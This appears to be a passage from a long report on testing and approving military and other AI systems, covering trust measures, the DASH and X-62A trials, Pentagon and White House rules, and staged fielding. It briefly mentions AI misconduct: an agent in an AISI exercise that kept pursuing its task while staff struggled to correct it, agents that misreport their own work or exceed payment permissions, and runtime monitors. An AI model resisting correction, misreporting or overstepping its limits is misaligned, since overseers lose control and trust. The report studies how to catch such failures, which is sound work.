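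| Reliance | How often analysts follow right labels and wrong ones, and what they check first | Whether they believed the agent or were short of time |
| Trust | A questionnaire before the first session and after each later one | Whether they act on their trust in the right cases |

Dissanayake and colleagues made a similar division, and their results show that the measures can disagree. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly they had checked each piece of code. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent failure and missed another, the rating averaged 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. But people who generally rated themselves higher did not do more checking than people who rated themselves lower. A supervisor could learn something from a change in one analyst's ratings, but should not use the ratings to decide which analyst is most careful.

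Pauses in typing distinguished the silent failures that people fixed from those they missed better than sensor data did. People spent 62 percent of the time without typing on tasks where they fixed the silent failure, compared with 43 percent where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, so a manager who took keyboard activity as a sign of diligence could get the ranking backwards. Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not reliably distinguish the two outcomes, and eye movements showed no consistent difference.

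### What trust questionnaires measure

Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) introduced a widely used trust questionnaire in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They collected words that people associate with trust and distrust, studied which ones people treat as similar, and wrote 12 statements from the results. Five statements express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7, and researchers often reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12.

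That average treats distrust as the opposite of trust. The National Academies cite more recent evidence that the two are related but separate, and recommend measuring them separately. An analyst who rates every statement 6, including the ones about distrust, averages 4.3 after the distrust ratings are reversed. An analyst who has no opinion and rates everything 4 averages 4.0. These similar scores would hide the fact that the first analyst may rely heavily on the agent while watching it closely.

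The Trust of Automated Systems Test is shorter, with nine statements, and suits military trials in which crews have little time for forms. Wojton, Porter and colleagues published its first validation in 2020. It gives one score for how well people think they understand the system, including its limits, and another for how well they think it performs. A low understanding score suggests a need for training, while a low performance score might mean that the agent performs poorly or that the analyst happened to see unusually bad results.

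Neither questionnaire can replace a record of what people do, because a score describes an attitude to the agent as a whole, while reliance varies from case to case. The two analysts in the first section who each accepted eight of twelve labels might give identical answers, although one got every final label right and the other got only four right. A person can also wrongly believe that they understand an agent. Testers can check this by showing the analyst ten images and asking which ones the agent will get wrong.

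Questionnaires and interviews are still useful for explaining behavior. The National Academies point out that people may distrust a well-performing AI system because it acts on information they cannot see. The log would show only that the analyst overrode the agent. If she explains that the label made no sense given the image in front of her, the designer can add the radar track the agent had used.

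### A worked example with 200 disagreements

Suppose that in the vehicle trial the analysts give a first answer, see the agent's label, and then give a final answer. Their first answers differ from the agent's labels on 200 images. Since there are only two possible labels, either the analyst or the agent must be right on each of these images.

| | Agent right (140) | Agent wrong (60) |
|---|---|---|
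| **Analyst switches to the agent's label** | 98, final answer right | 24, final answer wrong |
| **Analyst keeps the first answer** | 42, final answer wrong | 36, final answer right |

The analysts followed the agent's advice in 98 of the 140 cases where it was right (70 percent) and 24 of the 60 where it was wrong (40 percent). They also rejected wrong advice in 36 cases, so their final answers were right in 134 of 200 cases, or 67 percent. Always following the agent would have produced 140 right answers (70 percent), and never following it would have produced 60 (30 percent).

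Images on which the analyst and the agent initially agree should be counted separately, because they don't show whether the analyst would defer to the agent. Including them made "algorithm aversion" hard to interpret in the West Point study. They still affect overall accuracy, however. If there were 300 of them and both were right on 285, the analysts alone would score 69 percent on all 500 images, the agent alone 85 percent, and the two together about 84 percent. On the remaining 15 images where they agreed, both would make the same mistake, and no disagreement would prompt anyone to look again.

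The rates of 70 and 40 percent reflect both how well the analysts can tell right advice from wrong and how willing they are to switch at all. Signal detection theory separates the two. Its measure of the first is sensitivity, written *d*′:

*d*′ = *z*(0.70) − *z*(0.40) = 0.524 − (−0.253) ≈ 0.78

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The calculation assumes that analysts' impressions of right advice and of wrong advice follow two bell curves of the same width, and *d*′ is the distance between their centers. A value of zero would mean that analysts followed right and wrong advice equally often. At 0.78, an analyst who saw one right label and one wrong label side by side would pick the right one about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The analysts can tell right advice from wrong to some extent,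 but the two often look alike to them.

Another group might follow 90 percent of right advice and 70 percent of wrong advice. Its sensitivity is almost the same, at 0.76, so these analysts are no better at spotting errors. But their final answers are right in 144 cases, or 72 percent. They score higher because they switch more readily and the agent is right in most disagreements. With a sensitivity of 0.78, analysts could not get much above 72 percent however readily they switched. To reach 80 percent, they would need nearly twice the sensitivity, which would take better evidence on the screen or more skill with the images.

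Henrique and Santos score poor calibration by how much reward a team loses compared with the best possible decisions. With one point for each right answer, the first group loses 66 points and always obeying the agent loses 60. The ranking would reverse if a wrong answer from the agent did twice as much harm as one from the analyst, because the first group would lose 42 + 48 = 90 points and always obeying would lose 120. The analysts would then be worth having despite their lower accuracy. The testers have to agree on such weights before they see the results, or they can choose whichever ones favor the system.

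### How much 200 disagreements can show

The analysts followed wrong advice 40 percent of the time, but that figure rests on only 60 cases. If the cases are independent, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 60) ≈ 0.12

or about 12 points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 52 percent. The margin for right advice is about 8 points, because there are more cases, and sensitivity could be as low as 0.4 or as high as 1.2.

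The shortfall against the agent is also uncertain. The analysts did worse than the agent on 42 images and better on 36, a net loss of six images, or 3 points, with a margin of about 9 points either way. This trial is therefore too small to show whether the analysts make the results better or worse. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take roughly 1,700 disagreements.

Independence is a generous assumption when each person supplies many answers, because some people are more easily persuaded than others. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

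1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of cases per person and *r* is how strongly one person's cases resemble each other. If ten analysts each meet six wrong labels and *r* is 0.2, the variance doubles. The 60 cases are then worth 30 independent ones, and the margin grows from 12 points to about 18. Sixty analysts who each met one wrong label would keep it at 12, so it is usually better to recruit more people than to give the same people more images.

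Dissanayake and colleagues compared silent failures that immediately followed a visible failure with those separated from one by a correct task. When they treated every task as independent, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance was 2.3 percent. Allowing for several tasks coming from the same person raised it to 4.6 percent, just under the usual 5 percent threshold.

### DASH: AI-generated courses of action

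The US Air Force has run some of the best-known military trials of people and AI working together. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) brings software teams and air battle managers to Las Vegas for two weeks at a time. Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The series began in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

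ExecutiveGov describes a two-phase design in which battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools and training, then through a similar one with prototypes that the software teams had built during the sprint. This provides the comparison with people alone that many demonstrations lack. But if every crew works without the prototypes first, the crews also benefit from practice with the scenario in the second phase.

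At DASH 2, in July 2025, six companies and one Air Force team built tools to choose the best available weapon for a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people alone, with about the same accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. At that rate, a crew would have about 300 solutions to each problem and three minutes to deal with it.

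The published speeds are hard to reconcile. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, said the machines' recommendations were 16 times faster. An airman told the same reporter that the task had taken about 10 minutes without AI, so a 10-second recommendation would be 60 times faster. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a comparison of 10 seconds with 16 minutes, a factor of 96. These figures probably cover different parts of the task, and a buyer would need to know which of them include the time a person spends checking the result.

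The tools also varied in quality. Ohlund estimated that a single correction to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent. One of the battle managers also saw tools give inaccurate results or fail to recognize a message.

DASH 3 followed in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The tools now had to generate complete courses of action, such as a bomber's route, its refueling and the suppression of air defenses. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official account, reports that the machines took under a minute and that the best of them produced viable and tactically valid plans 97 percent of the time. People took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

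This compares the best machines with people in general, which favors the machines. Suppose all seven tools really produced viable plans 90 percent of the time and the judges scored 30 plans from each. There would be about a three-in-four chance that at least one tool scored 97 percent or better by luck. Henley does not say how many plans were judged, what the seven tools averaged, who the judges were, or whether they knew which plans came from a machine.

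The human score may also be low because the work was unfamiliar. At DASH 2 the scenarios included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers and cyber operations, and one battle manager told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. If that was also true at DASH 3, the 48 percent reflects how well people do a job the Air Force might give them in future, and is a poor estimate of how well they do their present one.

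The most important missing figure is how well people and machines did together. The DASH 2 demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the tools, but the published numbers describe the machines' recommendations and don't show how often a crew chose a good plan from the list or rejected a bad one. A crew that takes the first plan it sees will have the same error rate as the tool, and a crew that replaces good plans with its own could do worse.

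The experiments also left a known weakness largely untested. Software in the earlier trial had recommended infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, but the DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund said his team had observed no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. But Henley mentions no planted errors, and without them nobody can say how many errors the team would have noticed.

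The evidence on trust consists of quotations. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen was skeptical at first but came to trust the tools after seeing output she called "about 80% solutions". Her account is encouraging because she knew the plans were imperfect and describes them as a starting point, but it does not show how often she or anyone else accepted a flawed plan.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in one workflow to identify objects, match weapons or other capabilities to them, and generate courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management experiment* (2026) quotes a captain who said the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now finish five or six in that time. Some of that gain may have come from the week's practice. The Air Force was still analyzing the data, and linking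 the tools makes the analysis harder because an error by the first tool can lead to a sensible plan for the wrong object.

A later official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH experiment*, describes software that compared baseline runs with runs using the companies' tools and immediately showed the results to developers and operators. The account gives no figures for either set of runs.

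Giving developers immediate feedback and seating them beside the battle managers are good ways to improve software. But they also make DASH a weak test of readiness, because the tools change during the trial and the developers learn what the judges want. The Air Force could fix this cheaply by freezing the best version at the end of each sprint, planting errors in its output, and giving that version to a crew that has never seen it.

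### Air Combat Evolution and the X-62A

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, runs the Air Combat Evolution program, which uses dogfighting (close combat between aircraft) to study whether pilots will trust an AI to fly while they manage the wider battle. In 2020, before the program's live flights, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The result showed the agent could win simulated dogfights, but because the pilot was its opponent, it didn't show whether pilots would trust it.

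DARPA described its method for measuring trust in a 2021 announcement, *Collaborative Air Combat Autonomy Program Makes Strides*. Researchers at the University of Iowa fitted an L-29 jet trainer with sensors that recorded a pilot's physical responses and gaze. The pilot sat in the back seat and worked on a battle-management task on a screen. A safety pilot in front carried out maneuvers that an AI had chosen, so the AI seemed to be flying. The researchers compared the time the pilot spent looking outside to check on the aircraft with the time spent on the task.

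Tracking how often pilots look outside measures their behavior during the flight, which is an advantage over asking them afterwards. But a pilot may stop looking outside because he trusts the AI, because the task on the screen is absorbing, or because he knows a human is in the front seat. Researchers also cannot use this measure to distinguish justified trust from complacency unless the AI sometimes fails. They could have the safety pilot occasionally imitate an AI mistake, such as starting a turn too late, and time how long the pilot in the back takes to object. DARPA's announcement gave no figures for how often pilots looked outside or how this changed with experience.

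The program then moved to the X-62A, an F-16 modified to let software fly it. DARPA announced in 2024 that AI agents had flown the aircraft on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and had fought practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. It did not disclose who won. Safety pilots were aboard and did not have to switch the AI off during the dogfights. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software over the series of flights, so the flights tested more than one version.

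The absence of takeovers is useful evidence about safety but ambiguous evidence about trust. A test pilot may let a maneuver he dislikes continue because he knows exactly when he would have to step in. A squadron pilot might take over sooner, or too late. To find out, testers would need to run trials with squadron pilots and record every takeover and whether it was necessary.

In May 2024 an AI-controlled fighter jet carried Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reported that it flew at more than 550 miles an hour as it pursued a crewed jet. Kendall said afterwards that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. His opinion mattered because he could influence what the Air Force bought. But the flight only showed him how the AI maneuvered and gave him no evidence of how it chooses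 targets.

By July 2026 the work had spread to ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling one in flight at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida while people supervised. The aircraft is one of a group that the Air Force and DARPA have converted for such tests. A larger group of aircraft could allow many pilots to fly with the same version of an agent, which is what the trust research most lacks.

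### What the Pentagon's test manual requires

The Pentagon's manual DoDM 5000.101 covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testing examines whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. The manual took effect on December 9, 2024. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries up to July 10, 2026, lists it with no recorded changes.

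DoD (2024) requires testers to evaluate the AI model, the complete system and the "human-machine team". They must measure how often the system does its task correctly, how often it does something unintended, and how well users can predict and interpret its actions, including when it operates outside the conditions it was built for. They must also test whether users can recognize unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent harm, which in practice calls for planted or simulated failures. Each program's test plan must include a strategy for evaluating the human-machine team.

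Under the manual, developers may see the data they use to train and adjust a model, and they share one set of test data with the testers. A second test set must stay hidden from the developers. It must contain examples that do not appear in the other sets, represent real operations, and allow for faulty inputs. For the vehicle agent, this could mean images from a region and season that the developers never saw, some taken with a damaged sensor. This rule prevents the problem at DASH, where developers improved their tools on scenarios much like the final one.

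The manual is less exact about people. It requires evidence of "confidence between the user and the DoD system", but a high questionnaire score might seem to satisfy this even if users trusted the system too much. It sets no minimum number of users or of cases in which the agent gives wrong advice, and it does not require a comparison with people working alone. A program could therefore follow the manual without learning whether its operators improve on the agent. Testers can add the comparison to their own plans, since the manual does not prevent it.

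The manual's largest gap is in the types of AI it covers. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as the vehicle agent might. It explicitly excludes reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until procedures for testing them mature. That leaves out the language models on GenAI.mil and those that help staff select targets through Maven, and it would also leave out an agent like the winner of DARPA's 2020 dogfights, which used reinforcement learning.

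Other rules still call for testing such systems. DoD (2025), a Pentagon guidebook on testing autonomous systems during development, recommends adversarial testing, continuous testing and "cognitive instrumentation", which records how the system perceives its surroundings and reaches decisions so that testers can see why it acted. It also recommends runtime assurance, in which a simpler safeguard monitors the system as it operates and can intervene.

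A team testing a generative agent can still use most of the manual's methods. Hidden test cases and planted failures work as well for an agent that drafts a supply plan as for one that labels vehicles. Scoring is harder because two good supply plans may look nothing alike. Testers will need experienced planners to judge the plans without knowing whether a person, an agent or both together produced them.

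## Approving the system, fielding it in stages and responding to failures

In the vehicle trial above, analysts followed the agent's wrong labels 40 percent of the time. A commander might accept that rate if the labels only set the order in which analysts look at images, because a person will still see every image, but should refuse it if the labels help to choose targets. The approval has to state which use it permits, because a vague one could permit both.

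### What an approval needs to state

A useful approval states what the agent is for, the limits on its use, the evidence that it works within those limits, the remaining risk, and who accepts that risk. An approval for the vehicle agent might allow a unit to use version 3 to sort daytime images of roads in the region where testers tried it. It would also state that the agent will mislabel some military vehicles, so analysts will look at those vehicles later than they should, and that Colonel Reyes, the unit's commander, accepts that risk until March 31.

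The version number and expiry date matter because the test results are weak evidence about a model the supplier has since changed. Naming one person matters because a committee can approve a system without any member feeling responsible for it. Reyes also needs the power to refuse approval, which she lacks in practice if her superiors have already announced a fielding date.

She is accepting the risk partly on behalf of other people, such as the soldiers who depend on her analysts. An approval should therefore list who could be harmed as well as how.

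### A short safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Regulators and armed forces have long used safety cases for hazards such as nuclear plants and military aircraft. Several smaller claims support the main claim, each with its own evidence, so critics can challenge them separately.

A hypothetical company receives about 1,000 routine invoices a month and wants its agent to pay some of them without asking a clerk.

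| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Letting the agent pay known suppliers up to $2,000 per invoice will cost less than $5,000 a month, on average, in wrong payments |
| It seldom pays wrongly | It would have made 4 wrong payments on 4,000 real invoices |
| It cannot exceed its limits | Separate payment software blocked all 200 test attempts to pay more or use a new bank account |
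| Staff can stop it | In a drill, clerks switched it off and resumed manual payments within 20 minutes |
| Assumptions | Same model version, same kinds of invoice, enough clerks to take over |
| Accepted by | The finance director, for six months |

Four errors in 4,000 trials give a 95 percent upper bound on the error rate of about 0.23 percent. At that rate, the company would make an average of 2.3 wrong payments a month. At $2,000 each, these would cost it $4,600 a month if it recovered none of the money.

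A critic could still refute the argument. The 4,000 invoices were ordinary, so they are poor evidence about fraud. A dishonest supplier could send 50 false invoices for $1,900 each and collect $95,000 without triggering either block. The company could respond by adding a daily limit for each supplier and testing that too. The main benefit of writing the case down is that it helps people find such gaps before approval.

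A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise that misses serious dangers. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work on the safety case would have exposed the danger. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already trust a system are badly placed to look for reasons it might fail, so the reviewer should gain nothing from approval.

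### Memorandum 11

On June 5, 2026, the White House set out new terms for approving national security AI in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each word. The questions in the last column apply those definitions to the hypothetical convoy agent.

| Term | Definition, in brief | Question for the convoy agent |
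|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | How often are its routes passable when its data is current? |
| Robustness | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended conditions | What happens when a bridge survey is out of date or an enemy has altered the map? |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behavior to pursue given objectives | If orders put safety ahead of speed, do the routes change? |
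| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results, and correct it as needed | Can the officer see that a route has failed and redirect the trucks in time? |

An agent can meet one of these standards and fail another. In AISI's July exercise, Claude Mythos 5 kept pursuing its task, but staff were slow to correct it. The definitions focus less on the people using the system. Controllability comes closest to covering them, but an official might accept that an officer is *able* to monitor an agent without asking whether she has time to.

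Another provision requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a supplier from quietly replacing the version that testers examined. The provision also bars arrangements that would let a company switch off a system or prevent its use, which was part of the dispute with Anthropic.

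By September 3, 90 days after signing, the Pentagon had to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and other officials had to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems. By October 3, defense and intelligence leaders had to speed up the purchase of new models from several vendors, draft a joint strategy for managing AI risk, and submit standard test methods to two White House officials. The methods would be public only "where appropriate", so agencies that met the deadline may not have published them.

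Observers read the memorandum in opposite ways. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a turn towards caution, partly because the memorandum calls for rigorous testing. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), criticized its treatment of constitutional rights as "lip service". The text can support either reading, because it orders agencies both to remove "unnecessary barriers" and to test rigorously, without explaining how to decide whether a test is an unnecessary barrier.

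### Directive 3000.09 and its overdue update

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand.

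Senior officials must also approve some weapons before development and again before fielding. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, distinguish this policy review from legal review, which determines whether anyone could lawfully use the weapon, and from test and evaluation, which establishes what it can do. All three draw on much of the same evidence, but passing one does not guarantee passing the others.

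The senior review's reputation may have slowed work on autonomous weapons more than actual reviews did. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. The deputy secretary can waive most of it for urgent military need. But according to Lawfare, some leaders in the department had treated the directive as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems. A count of completed reviews would miss any project that sponsors dropped because they expected a long wait.

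No updated directive had appeared publicly by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, nor had the standard test methods. On September 23, Wood and Hamilton still described the 2023 review as current policy and its revision as a proposal. The Pentagon may have completed one or both documents without announcing it, but a program office that had not been told still had to work from the 2023 directive and a test manual that does not cover generative AI.

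The argument over the update therefore began before the text was public. In a letter to Hegseth on June 12, Senator Gallego (2026) objected to the 90-day deadline and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by decision-support systems' recommendations. He also warned that an accident could lead an ally to close its bases to American forces, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. He had received no reply by the following week, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

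Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision and co-wrote the aircraft-identification studies, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons and that the existing directive could adapt to new technology. He wanted Congress to require human judgment over the use of force by law. The Senate's defense bill would do some of this by requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" in AI-planned attacks, but it does not define those levels. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that any policy on this technology could be out of date in six months.

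A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That claim is stronger than the directive, which permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated them. Such confusion matters in practice because the definition of an autonomous weapon determines which projects need senior review. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people disagreed about what the term meant, and that the Pentagon should update its definitions without starting again.

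### GAO's findings on responsibility and staff

The Pentagon's Responsible AI program is meant to make its systems safe and trustworthy. According to an October 14, 2026 GAO report, the program was also meant to speed up adoption by overcoming users' uncertainty and hesitancy. The department's policy therefore treats safety work as a way to earn trust.

Responsibility is divided between the CDAO, which issues guidance and policy, and the armed services and defense agencies, which carry them out and find their own staff. Until August 2025 the CDAO reported to the deputy secretary of defense. It now reports to the research and engineering chief, Emil Michael, who has publicized GenAI.mil's rapid growth. The change could help safety staff get involved early, but it puts them under an official who wants fast adoption.

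The council that was supposed to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes GAO's warning that, without a charter setting out roles and meeting frequency, the council "is at risk of lapsing again". Officials in four parts of the department said collaboration would have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The CDAO attributed the lapse to other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI.

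The vacancies in the Responsible AI office were likely to last, because CDAO officials did not expect to fill them during a reorganization. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still unfinished.

GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. An official cannot knowingly accept a risk that the program has not identified, and without monitoring may not learn that an accepted risk has grown.

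GAO acknowledged that ten uses out of at least 378 cannot show how common these gaps are. The survey also dates from summer 2025, before the January strategy made speed the priority. The Pentagon agreed to GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing needs, but GAO still listed both as open.

The Pentagon's inspector general had reported similar problems in November 2024. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* found that the CDAO was overdue in producing an AI policy and a plan for carrying out its adoption strategy.

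### British and European rules on oversight

Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). They cover the Ministry of Defence's use of AI in general, including office assistants and planning tools that fall outside the American directive on weapons. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI, whom staff can ask when a project's risks are unclear.

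JSP 936 calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education. NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and the American directive also uses the word "appropriate". This wording lets one rule cover both a missile battery and a payroll tool, but an officer who gives a reviewer ten seconds per target and one who gives her ten minutes could each claim to comply. A safety case therefore has to specify details such as the longest queue a reviewer may handle and the share of planted errors she must catch.

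The European Union's AI Act sets more specific requirements for civilian organizations. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and education. Designers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Organizations using these systems must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job.

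The training experiment by Bahner and colleagues suggests that awareness alone offers little protection. A company could satisfy the wording with an on-screen warning, but its overseers would learn more from practice with planted errors.

The duty is also not yet in force. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the requirements for many high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for others to August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Software that identifies vehicles for an army is therefore exempt, but it could come under the Act if a police force used it.

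### Approving quickly or waiting for more tests

Delays in approving a system can lead to deaths. If drones are attacking a base every week, its defenders go without a working counter-drone weapon for each month it spends in review. In November 2026, Hegseth issued guidance intended to shorten the Pentagon's long approval process for such weapons, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

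Software makes the problem harder because testing one version can take longer than building the next. Wood and Hamilton note that Ukrainian forces adapt their systems within days, and that models benefit from retraining on recent battlefield data. A force that waits for complete evidence may therefore field a model that is thoroughly tested but out of date. Fielding a system also produces evidence that laboratory tests cannot, such as how tired crews respond to a false alarm at night.

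A failure can do damage beyond the immediate harm. Operators who see an agent fail in its first week may refuse to use the corrected version, and one bad accident can set back a whole class of systems, as Kevin Fahey feared after SWORDS. Users may also give an untested agent tasks its developers never considered. Fielding a system produces evidence only if someone records the failures, and three of the ten programs in GAO's survey had no guarantee of that.

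The disagreement over whether to field an agent now or test it first can depend on how likely testing is to reveal a serious fault. Suppose a counter-drone agent would save two lives a month, and three months of testing have a 10 percent chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise kill 30 people. During the wait, six people would die whom the agent could have saved, while testing would prevent an average of three deaths, so the commander should field the agent now. If the chance of revealing such a fault is 30 percent, testing would prevent an average of nine deaths, so the commander should test first. Neither side usually knows this probability, but a short test may narrow the estimate. If the first two weeks would reveal most of the serious faults, there is a good case for testing for those two weeks even in an emergency.

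Wood and Hamilton propose to save time by starting the review earlier. Armed forces would place legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, which could consult them while developing a weapon. A flaw that reviewers find at the end may force engineers to redo every version built on top of it, whereas an adviser might catch it in the first month. However, companies would decide whether to ask for advice, and those with the most to hide might not ask. An adviser who has helped shape a design may also find it hard to reject, so someone else should give the weapon final approval.

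### Fielding in stages

An organization can partly avoid choosing between speed and evidence by giving the agent authority gradually. The agent first runs unseen alongside current practice, so its mistakes do no harm. It then works under supervision, acts alone within narrow limits, and finally moves into wider use. The thresholds below are examples for the invoice agent, and a hospital or an air base would need different ones.

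| Stage | Advance if | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|
| **Unseen:** processes every invoice, but staff use none of the results | No more than 4 wrong payments in 4,000 invoices | It tries to exceed its permissions |
| **Supervised:** recommends each payment, and a clerk decides | Clerks catch at least 18 of 20 planted errors and work faster than before | Clerks catch fewer than 15 of 20 in a later test |
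| **Limited independence:** pays known suppliers up to $2,000 | No more than 10 wrong payments in six months | 4 wrong payments in a month, or any payment outside the limits |
| **Wider use:** does the same work in other offices | Each office first repeats the unseen stage on its own invoices | As above, for each office separately |

In the unseen stage, someone has to settle the cases where the agent and the clerk disagree, because the clerk may be wrong. This stage measures the agent's errors but not how people will respond to them, so the second stage uses planted errors. Even if the clerks catch 18 of 20, their true catch rate could be as low as 72 percent. An agent that negotiates with suppliers could not run unseen, because its messages would change what the suppliers did next.

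A threshold for withdrawal should rarely be crossed by chance, but it should be crossed soon after a real decline. If the agent makes one wrong payment in 1,000, as it did in the unseen stage, it will reach four wrong payments in about 2 percent of months, or roughly once in four years. If an update raises the error rate to five in 1,000, the agent has a 73 percent chance of reaching four in the first month.

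This works only if the company finds out about the errors. If half of the wrong payments go undetected, the chance of catching the same decline in the first month drops to about 24 percent. Clerks should keep checking a random sample, even after several months with few reported errors. For very harmful failures, the company should act on the first one instead of waiting for a set number. A single payment outside the limits should stop the agent at once, because it means a safeguard has broken.

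Withdrawing the agent also requires people who can still do the work. A company that cuts its payments team from six clerks to one during the third stage makes the fourth stage hard to reverse. It could instead keep enough clerks to take over, and have them process invoices by hand one day a month to keep up the skill. The estimate of what the agent saves should include these costs.

### Repairing trust after a failure

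People may not want to use an agent again after it fails, even once engineers have fixed it. Experiments have tested several ways to restore their trust. In *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (2021), Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues had people carry out a mission in a simulation like a first-person shooter game, with an agent that failed to detect an approaching enemy. Afterwards the agent gave an explanation, expressed regret, did both or did neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the agent expressed regret, and it recovered more when the agent also gave an explanation.

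The timing of attempts to restore trust also matters. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had 319 people follow a robot through a simulated office evacuation after it had made a mistake. An apology, a promise to do better and extra reasons to trust the robot could each restore trust if they came when the robot next asked to be followed, but none worked immediately after the mistake.

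In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert tested whether apologies, denials, explanations and promises could restore trust in a robot after it made mistakes. The 240 participants worked with a virtual robot that made three mistakes, and none of the four methods fully restored their view of it as trustworthy after repeated failures.

Research on trust between people suggests that demonstrated improvement has a more lasting effect. In *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), people who had lost money to an untrustworthy partner trusted that partner again after a consistent series of trustworthy actions, and a promise sped up the recovery. But if the partner had also deceived them, trust never fully recovered, even with a promise, an apology and good behavior. People may judge software differently, but the result is a reason to be especially careful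 with an agent that has misreported its own work.

Restoring trust is also not always desirable. An apology is easy for the agent's designer to add, and it can persuade people to rely on a system that is as faulty as before. In all of these experiments, higher trust counts as success. An organization should instead ask whether people now follow the agent more when it is right without following it more when it is wrong. This is a reason to fix the fault first and then show users the new test results, including the cases where the agent still fails.

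The study of timing suggests that a general briefing may not be enough. If the convoy agent chose a flooded road on Monday and recommends another river crossing on Thursday, the officer needs to know what has changed. A crew may also start a mission with a fair idea of the agent's reliability, then meet fog or lose a sensor. A warning that the agent has left the conditions it was tested in would give the crew a reason to lower their trust before the first error, and a second message could tell them when the sensor is working again.

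### A deleted database

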